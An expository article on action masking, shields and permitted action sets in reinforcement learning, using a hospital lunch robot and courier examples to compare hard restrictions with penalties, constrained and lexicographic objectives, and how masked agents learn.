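# Action masking, shielding and permitted action sets as ways to encode values in AI behaviour

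## What does it mean to restrict an agent's actions?

Action masking, shielding and permitted action sets control an artificial agent by limiting which actions it can take. They come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer who wants the program to respect a priority, such as not hitting pedestrians, can write the priority into the reward and rely on training to produce the right behaviour, or leave the reward unchanged and remove the actions that would violate it. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) sorts the methods of safe reinforcement learning into roughly these two groups.

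The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* connects restricting an agent's actions to supervisory control theory, an older part of engineering in which a high-level controller disables some of the actions of a lower-level one. An agent restricted in this way can still learn much of its behaviour from reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car in which fixed rules keep the car in the correct lane, within the speed limit and behind red lights, while the car learns to reach its destination quickly and drive smoothly.

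### A ward with six cells

Suppose a robot delivers lunch in a hospital ward. It starts in cell 1 and has to reach cell 3. A patient is asleep in cell 2.

| 1 (start) | 2 (sleeping patient) | 3 (delivery point) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |

The robot's position is the *state*. Its *actions* are north, south, east and west, and a move into an outer wall leaves it where it is. *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. On a dry floor they are all 0 or 1, so east from cell 1 always leads to cell 2. On a freshly mopped floor, east from cell 5 might lead to cell 6 with probability 0.9 and send the robot sliding north into cell 2 with probability 0.1. The *reward* is −1 for every move, plus 10 for arriving at cell 3. Together, these four parts make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), provided that the next state depends only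 on the current state and action.

The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing: an action for each state, or a probability for each action in each state. What it tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that without discounting, the sum could be infinite in a task that never ends. With γ = 0.9 and a dry floor, the direct route (east, east) earns −1 and then 9, a return of 7.1. The detour (south, east, east, north) earns −1 three times before the 9, a return of about 3.85. Learning means finding the policy with the highest expected return, and on this reward that policy drives the robot straight past the patient's bed. The learning has worked correctly, but the reward has no term for the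 patient's sleep.

### Taking actions away

The *permitted action set*, written A(s), is the set of actions that the agent may take in state s. To keep the robot out of cell 2 on a dry floor, the designer has to remove east from cell 1 and north from cell 5. A(1) becomes {north, south, west}, A(5) becomes {east, south, west}, and the other cells keep all four actions.

The restriction creates a new decision problem with the same cells, transitions and reward, but fewer choices for the robot. If a policy fixes one action for each of the five cells where the robot still has a choice to make, the original ward has 1,024 policies and the restricted ward has 576. The best of the 576 takes the detour. All 576 were also available in the original problem, so the best restricted return can never be higher than the best unrestricted one, and the two are equal only if some best unrestricted policy uses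 only permitted actions. In the ward, the rule lowers the best return by about 3.25. The robot does not weigh that loss against the patient's sleep on each delivery, because the restricted problem contains no shorter route to compare with the detour.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the general construction. It starts with a set of failure states, here cell 2, and then takes the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever. An action belongs to a state's safe action set if every next state it could lead to is in this second set. A policy is admissible if it only picks actions from these safe action sets, and the restricted problem's optimal value is the highest expected return among admissible policies. The construction requires the agent to be able to avoid failure for ever because an action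 can be harmless in itself and still make an accident unavoidable. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, and safety shields look ahead in this way.

After the floor is mopped, moving east from cell 5 has a one in ten chance of ending in cell 2. The safe action set therefore excludes that move, which was the only remaining way to reach cell 3. The robot can move between cells 1, 4 and 5 indefinitely without waking anybody, but it never delivers lunch.

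Designers often have to work with only part of the true set of safe actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes actions that are safe from those that a checking procedure can prove safe. A sound procedure never passes an unsafe action but may reject a safe one, so the agent can lose good options because they could not be verified. When no action passes, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends lowering the safety requirement if the application allows it.

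### Before the choice, after it, or in the reward

The set A(s) describes what the agent may do. It leaves open where in the machinery the designer enforces it.

An *action mask* is a list that marks each action "yes" or "no" before the agent chooses. In cell 1, east is marked "no", so the policy gives it zero probability and divides all of its probability among the other three actions. The agent therefore cannot output east.

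*Replacement* changes the action after the policy has chosen it. The policy may still pick east in cell 1, but a separate component intercepts the command and carries out another one. Krasowski and colleagues describe several ways to select the substitute: a random safe action, the command of a fail-safe controller, or the permitted action closest to the original. Choosing the closest action makes sense for a steering angle but less so for compass directions, where it is unclear what "close" would mean. If the substitute is south, then for the robot, choosing east in cell 1 has the same effect as choosing south. Oh and colleagues formalise this view as a filtered MDP, in which the agent keeps all of its actions and the correcting component counts as part of the environment. The ward with these corrections is still an ordinary MDP as long as the corrections are fixed, a condition that *Shields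 for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states explicitly. If they change while the agent is learning, the effects of its actions change too.

A *shield* works out which actions could lead to a violation of a stated rule, now or later. It can either list those actions before the agent chooses or correct the choice afterwards. A shield may therefore act through a mask, but a mask can also be written by hand, as the ward's two removals could be.

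A *penalty* leaves east available in cell 1 but gives the robot a negative reward for taking it. Krasowski and colleagues class this as a soft constraint, under which the agent can explore every state and action and usually ends up with a safer policy, but without any formal guarantee. A constrained MDP is similar, but it tracks costs separately from the reward and caps their expected total. Because the cap applies to the average, it does not ensure that an unsafe event never happens, as Goodall and Belardinelli note.

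Designers can also combine blocking an action with penalising the agent for attempting it. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a protocol that blocks a catastrophic action before it reaches the real world and gives the agent an extremely negative reward for the attempt, so that the agent has a reason to stop trying.

### Why trial and error is not enough

The choice between these positions matters most while the agent is still learning. An agent that starts out ignorant has to *explore*, meaning that it takes actions whose consequences it does not yet know. *Safe exploration* is the problem of doing this without breaking the safety rule. The agent can still make mistakes. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* allows poor actions during learning but rules out catastrophic ones, which are orders of magnitude worse. García and Fernández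 (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, count damage to the learning system itself, as well as to any other system, as harm to be avoided.

Ordinary trial and error cannot meet this requirement, because the agent has to cause harm to learn that an action is harmful. The robot learns nothing from a penalty for waking the patient until it has entered cell 2. Common exploration methods make things worse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) observes that they choose actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, and so make no attempt to avoid danger. Under the optimistic method, the robot would enter cell 2 because it had never been there. More sophisticated methods that follow one coherent plan over a long stretch could be more harmful still, since carrying out a bad plan can do more damage than a few random missteps.

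Random exploration can also make an agent repeat a mistake it has already learned to avoid. Suppose the robot has learned not to go east from cell 1, but still picks one of its four actions at random one time in ten. It will go east on 2.5% of its visits to cell 1. Over a hundred visits, the chance that it wakes the patient at least once is about 92%. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that failures can continue after training for this reason, and adds that methods without external knowledge, which is information the agent has not gathered for itself, cannot avoid catastrophic failures completely.

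An agent may need only a little prior knowledge to avoid a dangerous action. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and could buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Choosing the book takes very little prior knowledge of tigers. A permitted action set is one way to give an agent such knowledge, and it can apply from the first step of training.

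### Rules that a finite record can refute

Only some rules can be enforced by removing actions, and most of these are *safety properties* in the technical sense used in computer science. A rule can be represented as the set of infinite histories it accepts. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a rule as a safety property if every history that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could make the history acceptable. The violation therefore happens at an identifiable point and cannot be remedied later.

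The rule "never enter cell 2" passes the test because once the record reads "cell 1, cell 2", nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the violation. More complex rules also pass, such as Alshiekh and colleagues' example that whenever a valve is opened, it must stay open for at least three seconds.

"Eventually help" fails the test because no finite record can refute it. Even if the robot has stood in cell 1 for a thousand steps, it may still deliver lunch at step 1,001. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, makes the same point about the rule that a variable x eventually equals 3, since only the entire infinite history could show that it never does. Rules that can still be satisfied after any finite record are called *liveness properties*. Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property. For example, the robot has broken the rule "deliver lunch within six moves" once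 it makes six moves without a delivery.

The distinction matters for permitted sets because a designer removes actions at particular steps. A safety violation happens at a particular step, so the designer can prevent it by removing an action at that step or earlier. An idle robot violates no safety rule at any step, and no single action causes the missing lunch. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a partial solution. A shield can keep a drone out of states from which it can no longer reach its destination, such as having an empty battery halfway there, and assume that the drone will keep trying its remaining actions until it arrives. Without an assumption like this, the shield has to force the right actions, and it is hard to decide when it should intervene because the drone might have arrived unaided a little later.

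Many instructions that people would actually give combine a safety property with a liveness property. In "Deliver lunch without waking the patient", not waking the patient is the safety property and delivering lunch is the liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Permitted action sets are well suited to encoding the safety part, while the liveness part is usually left to the reward.

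To compute with such rules, researchers write them in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time. The rules rely mainly on two of its operators, G and X. G means "always", so G(not in cell 2) holds if the robot is outside cell 2 at every step. X means "at the next step", so X(bell) holds if the robot's bell sounds one step from now. Alshiekh and colleagues combine them in the pattern G(r or X g), which requires that at every step either r is true or g is true at the next step. If r is "not in cell 5" and g is "bell", the robot must ring its bell on the step after any step it spends in cell 5, next to the patient.

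The permitted action set A(s) can depend only on what the state s records. Under this last rule, whether the robot must ring now depends on where it was a moment ago, which its present position does not show. The designer therefore has to make the state also record whether the robot has just been in cell 5.

### From a value to a list

A list of permitted actions can fail to express what people value at any step between the value and the list. In the ward, the value was that patients should be able to sleep, the rule was "never enter cell 2", and the list left out two actions. If the patient moves to cell 5, the robot still avoids cell 2, which is now empty, and goes straight through the occupied cell. If the robot's motor is loud enough to wake someone from the next cell, the list was inadequate from the start. And if the patient in cell 2 stops breathing, people would want the robot to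 go in, but the list doesn't permit it.

Enforcement works in all three cases, since the robot stays out of cell 2 as the designer specified. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that, in real systems, a shield can ensure that the agent never reaches a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies objects correctly. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield offers no protection there.

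How well a restriction works depends on how much the designer can foresee. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a robot helicopter whose programmers override its policy with a fixed climbing manoeuvre whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can fail in far more ways, and its designers are unlikely to be able to list them all beforehand.

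## What priority does a forbidden action express that a penalty does not?

A mask and a penalty can lead to the same behaviour, but only the penalty can be outweighed by a larger reward. Suppose a courier robot in the hospital can reach the pharmacy by a short route through the ward, which the staff have forbidden, or by a long route around it. The short route earns a reward of 10 and the long one earns 6. If the designer attaches a penalty c to the short route, the courier prefers the long one only when 10 − c < 6, so the penalty must exceed 4. If the reward for the short route rises to 100, perhaps because the pharmacy introduces a bonus for speed, the penalty must exceed 94. With a penalty of 50, the courier would follow the rule until the bonus arrived and break it on every trip afterwards. A mask removes the short route from A(s), so the courier takes the long one however large the reward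 for the short one becomes.

The penalty subtracts c from the courier's reward for going through the ward, so any gain larger than c outweighs the rule. The mask gives the rule *lexical priority*, which means the courier compares rewards only among routes that satisfy the rule. The term comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only between words that share a first letter.

### When a large penalty is enough

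A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tests this in a small simulated world where an agent can bring water to a thirsty person, which earns it thanks worth 3, or carry on with a task of its own. With a penalty c for harm, the agent prefers harm once its own task is worth more than 3 + c, so a penalty of 1 fails above 4 and a penalty of 1,000 fails above 1,003. Multiplying the value of the harmful action by a small factor has the same weakness. A factor of one half fails when a one-off reward exceeds 36, and a factor of one millionth fails when it exceeds about 34 million.

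Balogh also proves a general version, in which the values of the actions can be any real numbers and the permitted actions keep theirs. The agent is then certain to choose a permitted action only if every forbidden one counts as minus infinity, which amounts to removing it. But the same proposition shows that if all the values lie between −M and M, any penalty above 2M leads to the same choices as a veto. A designer who is sure that the reward for the short route will never exceed 100, and that the reward for the long one will always be 6, can use a penalty of 95 instead of a mask.

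Designers can easily underestimate M, because the value of an action includes the rewards that come later. Suppose a single trip through the ward gets the courier a keycard that raises the reward for every delivery, including that one, from 6 to 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra 4 per delivery adds up to 4 / (1 − 0.99) = 400. A penalty of 95 for one violation is then far too small, although the reward for a delivery never exceeds 10. With a mask, the designer does not need to estimate M. These thresholds apply to an agent that has already found its best policy, and how masked and penalised agents perform during training is a separate, empirical question.

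### A cap instead of a price

A constrained MDP limits how often the courier may break the rule. If the staff tolerate a 0.1 chance of a violation per trip, the courier does best by randomly choosing the short route through the ward on one trip in ten, for an average reward of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. If the reward for the short route rises to 100, the average rises to 15.4, but the courier still takes that route on only one trip in ten.

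The cap implies a penalty equal to the value of a violation at the margin. Tolerating a further 0.01 chance of a violation would add 0.04 to the average before the bonus, so the implied penalty is 4. After the bonus, it is 94. The designer chooses how often the courier may break the rule, and the implied penalty changes with the rewards. If the designer set the penalty instead, the rewards would determine how often the courier breaks the rule. A cap of zero gives the same result as the mask.

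The courier has to randomise because a fixed choice of route would make the chance of a violation either 0 or 1. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) contrasts this kind of problem, a constrained MDP, with a lexicographic MDP, in which the reward is a list of numbers and the agent compares options on the second number only if they tie on the first. A lexicographic MDP with discounting has a policy that fixes one action per state and is best from every starting state, whereas the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts.

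Lexical priority also has a drawback when outcomes are uncertain. Shakerinava and colleagues formalise "safety first" as the requirement that any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one. If another route offered a reward of 1,000 with a one-in-a-million chance of straying into the ward, a courier that puts safety first would reject it and take the safe route's reward of 6. A penalty for entering the ward would have to exceed 994 million to have the same effect.

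A mask is cruder than a lexicographic ordering because it sorts routes into permitted and forbidden but does not rank the permitted ones by safety. If the designer decides that a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable, the risky route goes into A(s) and the courier takes it. When every route carries some risk, a permitted set that demands zero risk is empty, whereas a lexicographic agent can still take the least risky route.

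### Ranking several rules

A designer with several rules can rank them by nesting permitted sets. Let A₀(s) contain every action available in state s. For each rule in turn, starting with the most important, keep only the actions that satisfy it:

Aₖ(s) = the actions in Aₖ₋₁(s) that satisfy rule k, or all of Aₖ₋₁(s) if none do.

The agent then picks the action with the highest value from the last set. The second half of the definition is a fallback, which stops a minor rule from leaving the agent with no action to choose.

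Suppose the courier has three rules, in order of priority: keep the ambulance bay clear, deliver urgent blood within ten minutes, and stay out of the ward. It can go through the ward (worth 10), go the long way round, which takes fifteen minutes (worth 6), cut across the ambulance bay (worth 12), or wait (worth 0).

| | Ordinary delivery | Urgent blood |
|---|---|---|
| Available | ward, long, bay, wait | ward, long, bay, wait |
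| After the bay rule | ward, long, wait | ward, long, wait |
| After the blood rule | ward, long, wait | ward |
| After the ward rule | long, wait | none left, so ward |
| Choice | long | ward |

Urgent blood overrides the ward rule, but a bonus of 100, or of any size, would not, because reward comes last. A single penalty on the ward cannot capture that distinction unless the designer also sets a penalty for late blood and keeps both penalties in proportion to the pharmacy reward.

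The fallback ignores how badly an action breaks a rule. If two actions remain and both break the next rule, the courier treats them alike, even if one wakes a single patient and the other wakes twelve. Balogh addresses this by giving each action an acceptability score between 0 and 1. The agent may take any action that scores at least ½, and if none does, it may take only those with the highest score. In the water world, missing a request scores 0.2 and giving somebody poisoned water scores 0, so an agent with no harmless options lets the person go thirsty.

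The same nesting works on whole policies. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts with all policies, keeps those within a small margin ε of the best on the first objective, and then repeats the step on the remaining policies for each later objective. The size of ε matters because, if the first objective is to avoid violations, a margin of 0.1 returns the courier to the constrained MDP and its average of 6.4.

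Some proposals rank very different kinds of requirement in a single order of priority. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) puts "comply with shutdown" and "do not kill" at the top, and ranks the moral principles in a language model's standing instructions above its users' requests. The paper acknowledges that such an order is substantially harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain.

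### An acceptable region and a value function

*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, November 2026) proposes a general architecture that separates rules from rewards. Norms mark combinations of state and action as forbidden, permitted or obligatory, and so define an *acceptable region*. A value function v(s, a) measures how far an action promotes some value. The actions inside the region for state s form a permitted action set, from which the agent chooses the action with the highest v(s, a).

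The designer has to decide how to treat actions that no norm mentions. Under a permissive default, any action that isn't forbidden is acceptable, while under a restrictive default an action is acceptable only if a norm explicitly permits or requires it. If the hospital opens a new tunnel to the pharmacy, a courier with the permissive default may use it immediately, but one with the restrictive default has to wait until someone adds the tunnel to the list of permitted routes.

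At one extreme, the acceptable region contains everything and the agent is purely consequentialist. It judges actions only by the value they promote, so the courier takes the short route. At the other extreme, v is zero everywhere and the agent is purely deontic. It follows the norms but has no preference among the actions they allow, so the courier is indifferent between delivering and waiting, like the idle robot in the previous section.

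Sileno and Zurek note that a consequentialist agent can be rewritten as a deontic one, for example by obliging it to take the best action in each state, but that this loses information. An order to take the long route stays in force after the route floods, whereas an agent that still had the value function could revise its estimate and turn back. They also accept that an acceptable region may exclude highly valuable behaviour, so somebody has to keep checking whether the norms still serve their purpose. Their proposal is a conceptual sketch that they have not built or tested.

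In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (August 2026), Knoks and Slavkovik question whether an agent with this structure is moral at all. They observe that most work on value alignment through reinforcement learning has an agent maximise a non-moral reward under ethical constraints. Their example is a system that learned to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. It inferred a reward from demonstrations of the desired play, learned one policy from that reward and another from the ordinary game score, and switched between the two. They object that the inferred reward mixed points for eating dots with what were meant to be moral penalties. Because the system has no separate moral standard, they see no principled basis for calling any of its actions morally right or wrong.

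That objection applies more to the Pac-Man system than to a handwritten mask. The courier's rule is separate from its reward, and it does sort actions into right and wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves accept that when people have stipulated a set of norms as moral, compliance with those norms gives a clear criterion.

They also want a moral verdict to rest on reasons, such as a promise or a person in danger, which can be stronger or weaker and which explain why the action is right. This demand is harder for a mask to meet because a mask stores only the verdict, which is why the lunch robot kept avoiding cell 2 after the patient had moved.

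### Side constraints, and whether any priority should be absolute

Moral philosophers argued over this structure before anyone built it into a machine. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished two ways in which rights might guide action. Rights could be part of the goal, so that an agent tries to minimise total violations, or *side constraints*, which limit what the agent itself may do in pursuing its goals. Nozick favoured side constraints because they reflect the idea that people are ends and not merely means.

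A mask is a side constraint in this sense, but a lexicographic objective need not be, even if it ranks the same rule first. Suppose a faulty cleaning machine in the ward is about to wake a patient five times, and the courier could switch it off by going in and waking the patient once. A courier whose top priority is to minimise disturbances goes in, while a courier with a mask stays out, because the mask applies to its own action now, regardless of the five disturbances it could prevent. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that minimises its expected number of norm violations first and maximises reward last. Such an agent can choose one violation now to avoid several later, which a side constraint rules out.

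Many people would say that the courier should go in, and that no rule should hold whatever the consequences. Nozick largely avoided the question of whether side constraints may give way to prevent a catastrophe. Knoks and Slavkovik raise a version of this objection against fixed rankings. In their example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner passes a drowning child. The child matters more than the promise here, but philosophers generally accept that the relative importance of two such considerations can be reversed in other situations. The courier's ranking doesn't allow for this, so urgent blood overrides the ward rule even if obeying the rule would make the blood only seconds late and breaking it would wake twelve patients.

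A common compromise is to apply a rule only up to a threshold. Sileno and Zurek treat the absence of any acceptable option as an unresolved conflict between norms, and settle it with further rules about which norm gives way. One of their example rules overrides a norm only when the benefit or the harm avoided passes a critical level.

If the exception depends on the courier's own reward, the rule can again be traded against reward at a fixed rate. A ward rule that allows the short route when it is worth at least 90 more than the long one produces the same choices as a penalty of 90, apart from ties. But the designer can base the exception on something else, such as danger to a patient. The courier can then override the rule when a patient stops breathing, but not for a pharmacy bonus of any size.

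Lexical priority seems most defensible when a rule overrides only the considerations that should never count against it. The ward rule must override a delivery bonus, for example, but it need not override every other consideration. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. If the staff would accept a little noise for a much faster delivery, a penalty describes their view better than a mask does.

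### Requirements that no Markovian reward can capture

The penalties discussed so far failed because the designer chose the wrong number, but for some rules no number works. A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that no Markovian reward captures the instruction "visit the petrol station exactly once" for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward per step.

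The proof uses only a car that can stay on the road or drive to the station and back. A car that follows the instruction visits the station once and then stays on the road for ever, so its long-run average reward is the reward for a step on the road. A car that never visits has the same average, because a single trip makes no difference to an average over infinitely many steps. Any reward that makes the obedient car optimal therefore makes the disobedient one optimal too. This holds even if the designer knows everything about the environment.

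The result supports masks less than it may seem to, because the reward fails for lack of memory. The same paper shows that a reward does capture the instruction if it also depends on a small counter (no visits, one visit, more than one). It extends this to every requirement in linear temporal logic, the standard logic for rules about a single sequence of events. A mask needs the same counter and still enforces only the safety half of the instruction, by preventing a second visit.

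Memory does not solve every problem when the agent discounts later rewards, as most do. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows that some temporal-logic requirements have no equivalent discounted reward in a fixed MDP, even if the reward has memory. This result assumes that the translation must work without the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for distant violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 1,000 a hundred steps ahead counts for less than 0.03 today, although the rule "never enter the ward" applies equally at every step.

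Whether a reward is adequate also depends on whether it only has to make one policy optimal or has to rank all policies. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for any policy that fixes one action per state, some Markovian reward makes that policy optimal. A penalty above 4, for example, makes the courier's long route optimal. But outside a few degenerate cases, no Markovian reward can rank all policies in the order that a lexical priority or a constraint would. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to compare the imperfect ones correctly.

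Lexical priority and a penalty can rank couriers differently when waiting is an option. Suppose one courier always waits, while another delivers every time but takes the short route on one trip in a thousand, earning 6.004 on average. Lexical priority ranks the idle courier higher because it never breaks the rule. A penalty gives the same ranking only if it exceeds 6,004, or about 6 million if violations are a thousand times rarer, and no finite penalty does so for every frequency. The theorem establishes that the two orderings differ, but not that the lexical one is better, and it is far from obvious that the hospital would prefer the idle courier.

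Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for instructions about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". For each environment, some reward expresses the instruction, but no single reward expresses it in all of them. Restrictions have the same limit, as the safe action sets of Oh and colleagues also have to be worked out again when the environment changes.

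*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares many ways of stating an objective and finds that linear temporal logic, rewards with memory and long-run average rewards can each express a task that the others cannot. Logical rules therefore don't simply express more than rewards do.

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) respond to the limits of reward by keeping the mission in the reward and writing the norm as a separate logical constraint. Their logic can express constraints such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without passing a hazard". They suspect that the impossibility results also apply to this logic but note that nobody has shown this. Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the constraint and changes one action at a time, accepting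 only changes that raise the reward and still satisfy the constraint. It can get stuck at an inferior policy. In one small test with a looser constraint, it stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best policy that satisfied the constraint had a value of 78.71.

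## How does action masking work, and does the agent learn the rule?

A mask and a penalty can produce very different agents during training, even when both would lead to the same best policy. If an agent trained with a mask never takes a forbidden action, it may have learned the rule, or it may only have learned to act while something else enforces it.

### From scores to probabilities

In most current systems, the policy is a neural network that outputs a score for each action, called a *logit*, which can be any real number. A function called *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities:

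π(aᵢ | s) = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

An action with a higher logit gets a higher probability, and no action gets a probability of exactly zero.

Huang and Ontañón (2022), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain masking with four actions, which could be the lunch robot's four directions in cell 1. Each action has a logit of 1.0, so softmax gives each a probability of 0.25. The mask forbids east by replacing its logit with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying softmax. The exponential is then so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and the other three directions get 0.33 each. This method needs access to the logits, unlike the masks that *VAM* (2026) writes into a language model's prompt.

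The mask also changes what the robot learns. A *policy gradient* algorithm adjusts the network after each choice so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. Suppose the robot goes north and receives a return of 1. Without a mask, the gradient is 0.75 for north's logit and −0.25 for each of the others. With the mask, it is 0.67 for north, −0.33 for south and west, and 0 for east. The mask has overwritten east's logit, so changing that logit would not affect the outcome, and training leaves it unchanged.

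Huang and Ontañón argue that these updates are valid gradients for the masked policy, even though the mask comes from outside the network. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be a differentiable function of the network's parameters. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit as it is or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are too, and the theorem applies. The proof doesn't cover the policy that remains if somebody removes the mask.

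If the robot adds the masked gradient to its logits once, north rises to 1.67, south and west fall to 0.67, and east stays at 1.00. Without the mask, softmax would now give east a probability of 0.23, against 0.16 each for south and west, making east the second most likely action even though the robot has never taken it.

In a full network the logits share parameters, so other updates also make east's logit drift. In *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020), this drift went so far that a network trained under a hard mask put all of its probability on an invalid action. The mask removed that action, which left only actions with zero probability, and training collapsed after about 1.5 million steps.

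### Masks against penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. They first posted the work in June 2020 and revised it in May 2022, and the experiment is small by today's standards. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each resource its worker harvests and another 1 for each resource the worker brings back to base. Each game lasts at most 200 steps.

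To give an order, the agent must first select a unit by naming a square on the map. Usually only two squares hold a unit it can command, its base and its worker. A random selection is therefore valid with probability 2/16 (12.5%) on a 4×4 map but only 2/576 (0.3%) on a 24×24 map, even though the task is much the same.

Some agents trained with a mask over the choice of unit and attack target. They could still make other mistakes, such as ordering a move in an impossible direction. The others had no mask and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. Every agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over four random seeds.

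| Map | Return with mask | Best return with any penalty | Return after removing the mask | Invalid unit selections per game after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 150 |

On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask, while a penalty of 1 left the agent with a return of 0. On maps of 10×10 and larger, no penalty produced a return above 1. The masked agents found their first reward within 0.08% of the training time on every map, while the penalised agents took between 1.6% and 3.4% of it on the 10×10 map.

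In 11 of the 12 settings with a penalty above zero, agents almost never selected an invalid unit by the end of training. They had learned which units they could command, but on the larger maps they harvested almost nothing with them. Huang and Ontañón suggest that a large penalty discourages exploration. With no penalty, agents on the two largest maps selected a square with no valid unit at nearly every step.

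The comparison is somewhat unequal, because a masked agent receives a list of the units it can select at every step, while a penalised agent has to find this out by trial and error. Part of the mask's advantage comes from this information, which a designer can supply only if they know which actions are valid.

### Taking the mask away

When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the return fell to between 17.3 and 33.5. They conclude that the agents can still behave usefully without it, and on the three larger maps these agents did far better than any penalised agent. But the return doesn't show how often the agents tried invalid actions. On the 16×16 map, they selected an invalid unit about 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps, or on more than 80% of steps. The game discards such orders, so each one wastes only a little time, but if each had caused harm, the agent would have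 done harm on most of its steps.

Huang and Ontañón also tested a variant called naive masking, in which the agent picks its action with the mask but computes the gradient as if there were no mask. In the robot example, east would then get a gradient of −0.25 even though the robot can never choose it, so some information about the rule reaches the network. The variant did well on the smallest map, with a return of 59.6, and agents there learned to cross to the other side for more resources. But its policy changed much more abruptly between updates, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40, against 18% for standard masking. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) later found that standard masking was clearly better in the full game. Huang and Ontañón did not test the naive agents without a mask, so their results don't show whether the agents had learned the rule.

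Agents can come to depend on shields in the same way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that switching a shield off suddenly leaves an agent still too reliant on it. The paper proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time. The agent then sometimes takes an action the shield would have blocked, receives the negative reward, and learns to avoid that action. Because this lets the agent break the rule, it suits cases where the shield is overcautious and violations are unfortunate but not dangerous.

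### Why valid actions disappear without a mask

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identify another reason agents learn badly without a mask. An agent that learns an action is invalid in familiar situations can also avoid it in situations where it is valid.

One of their test environments is Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which only five to eight are usually valid at once. To descend to the next floor, the agent must be standing on a ladder and have killed at least eight monsters on the current floor. Early in training, it almost never meets these conditions. When it doesn't, trying to descend wastes a turn, so training lowers the logit for descending. Because the network uses the same parameters for every state, the logit also falls at ladders the agent has never seen.

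The proof assumes a simplified network. Let φ(s) be the features of state s, a list of numbers that describes it, and let the logit of action a be a weighted sum of those features. Suppose a is invalid in every state the agent has visited but valid in an unvisited state s\*. One update then lowers the logit of a in s\* by

κ = η φ(s\*) · E[c(s) φ(s)]

Here η is the learning rate and E is an average over visited states. The factor c(s) is the probability of choosing a in s, multiplied by how much worse than average a is there. If s\* has features similar to those of the visited states, κ is positive. Let K be the sum of these reductions over all updates so far, and n the number of actions. If all the logits start out equal, then

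π(a | s\*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

The bound holds because, in any state, the changes to the logits of all the actions add up to zero, so when one logit falls, others rise, and the softmax denominator cannot drop below its starting value. With 43 actions, the probability of descending starts at 1/43, or about 0.023, and a total reduction of 5.5 in its logit brings it below 0.0001. The probability falls exponentially with K, but K grows more slowly once the agent rarely tries the action, because c(s) shrinks too.

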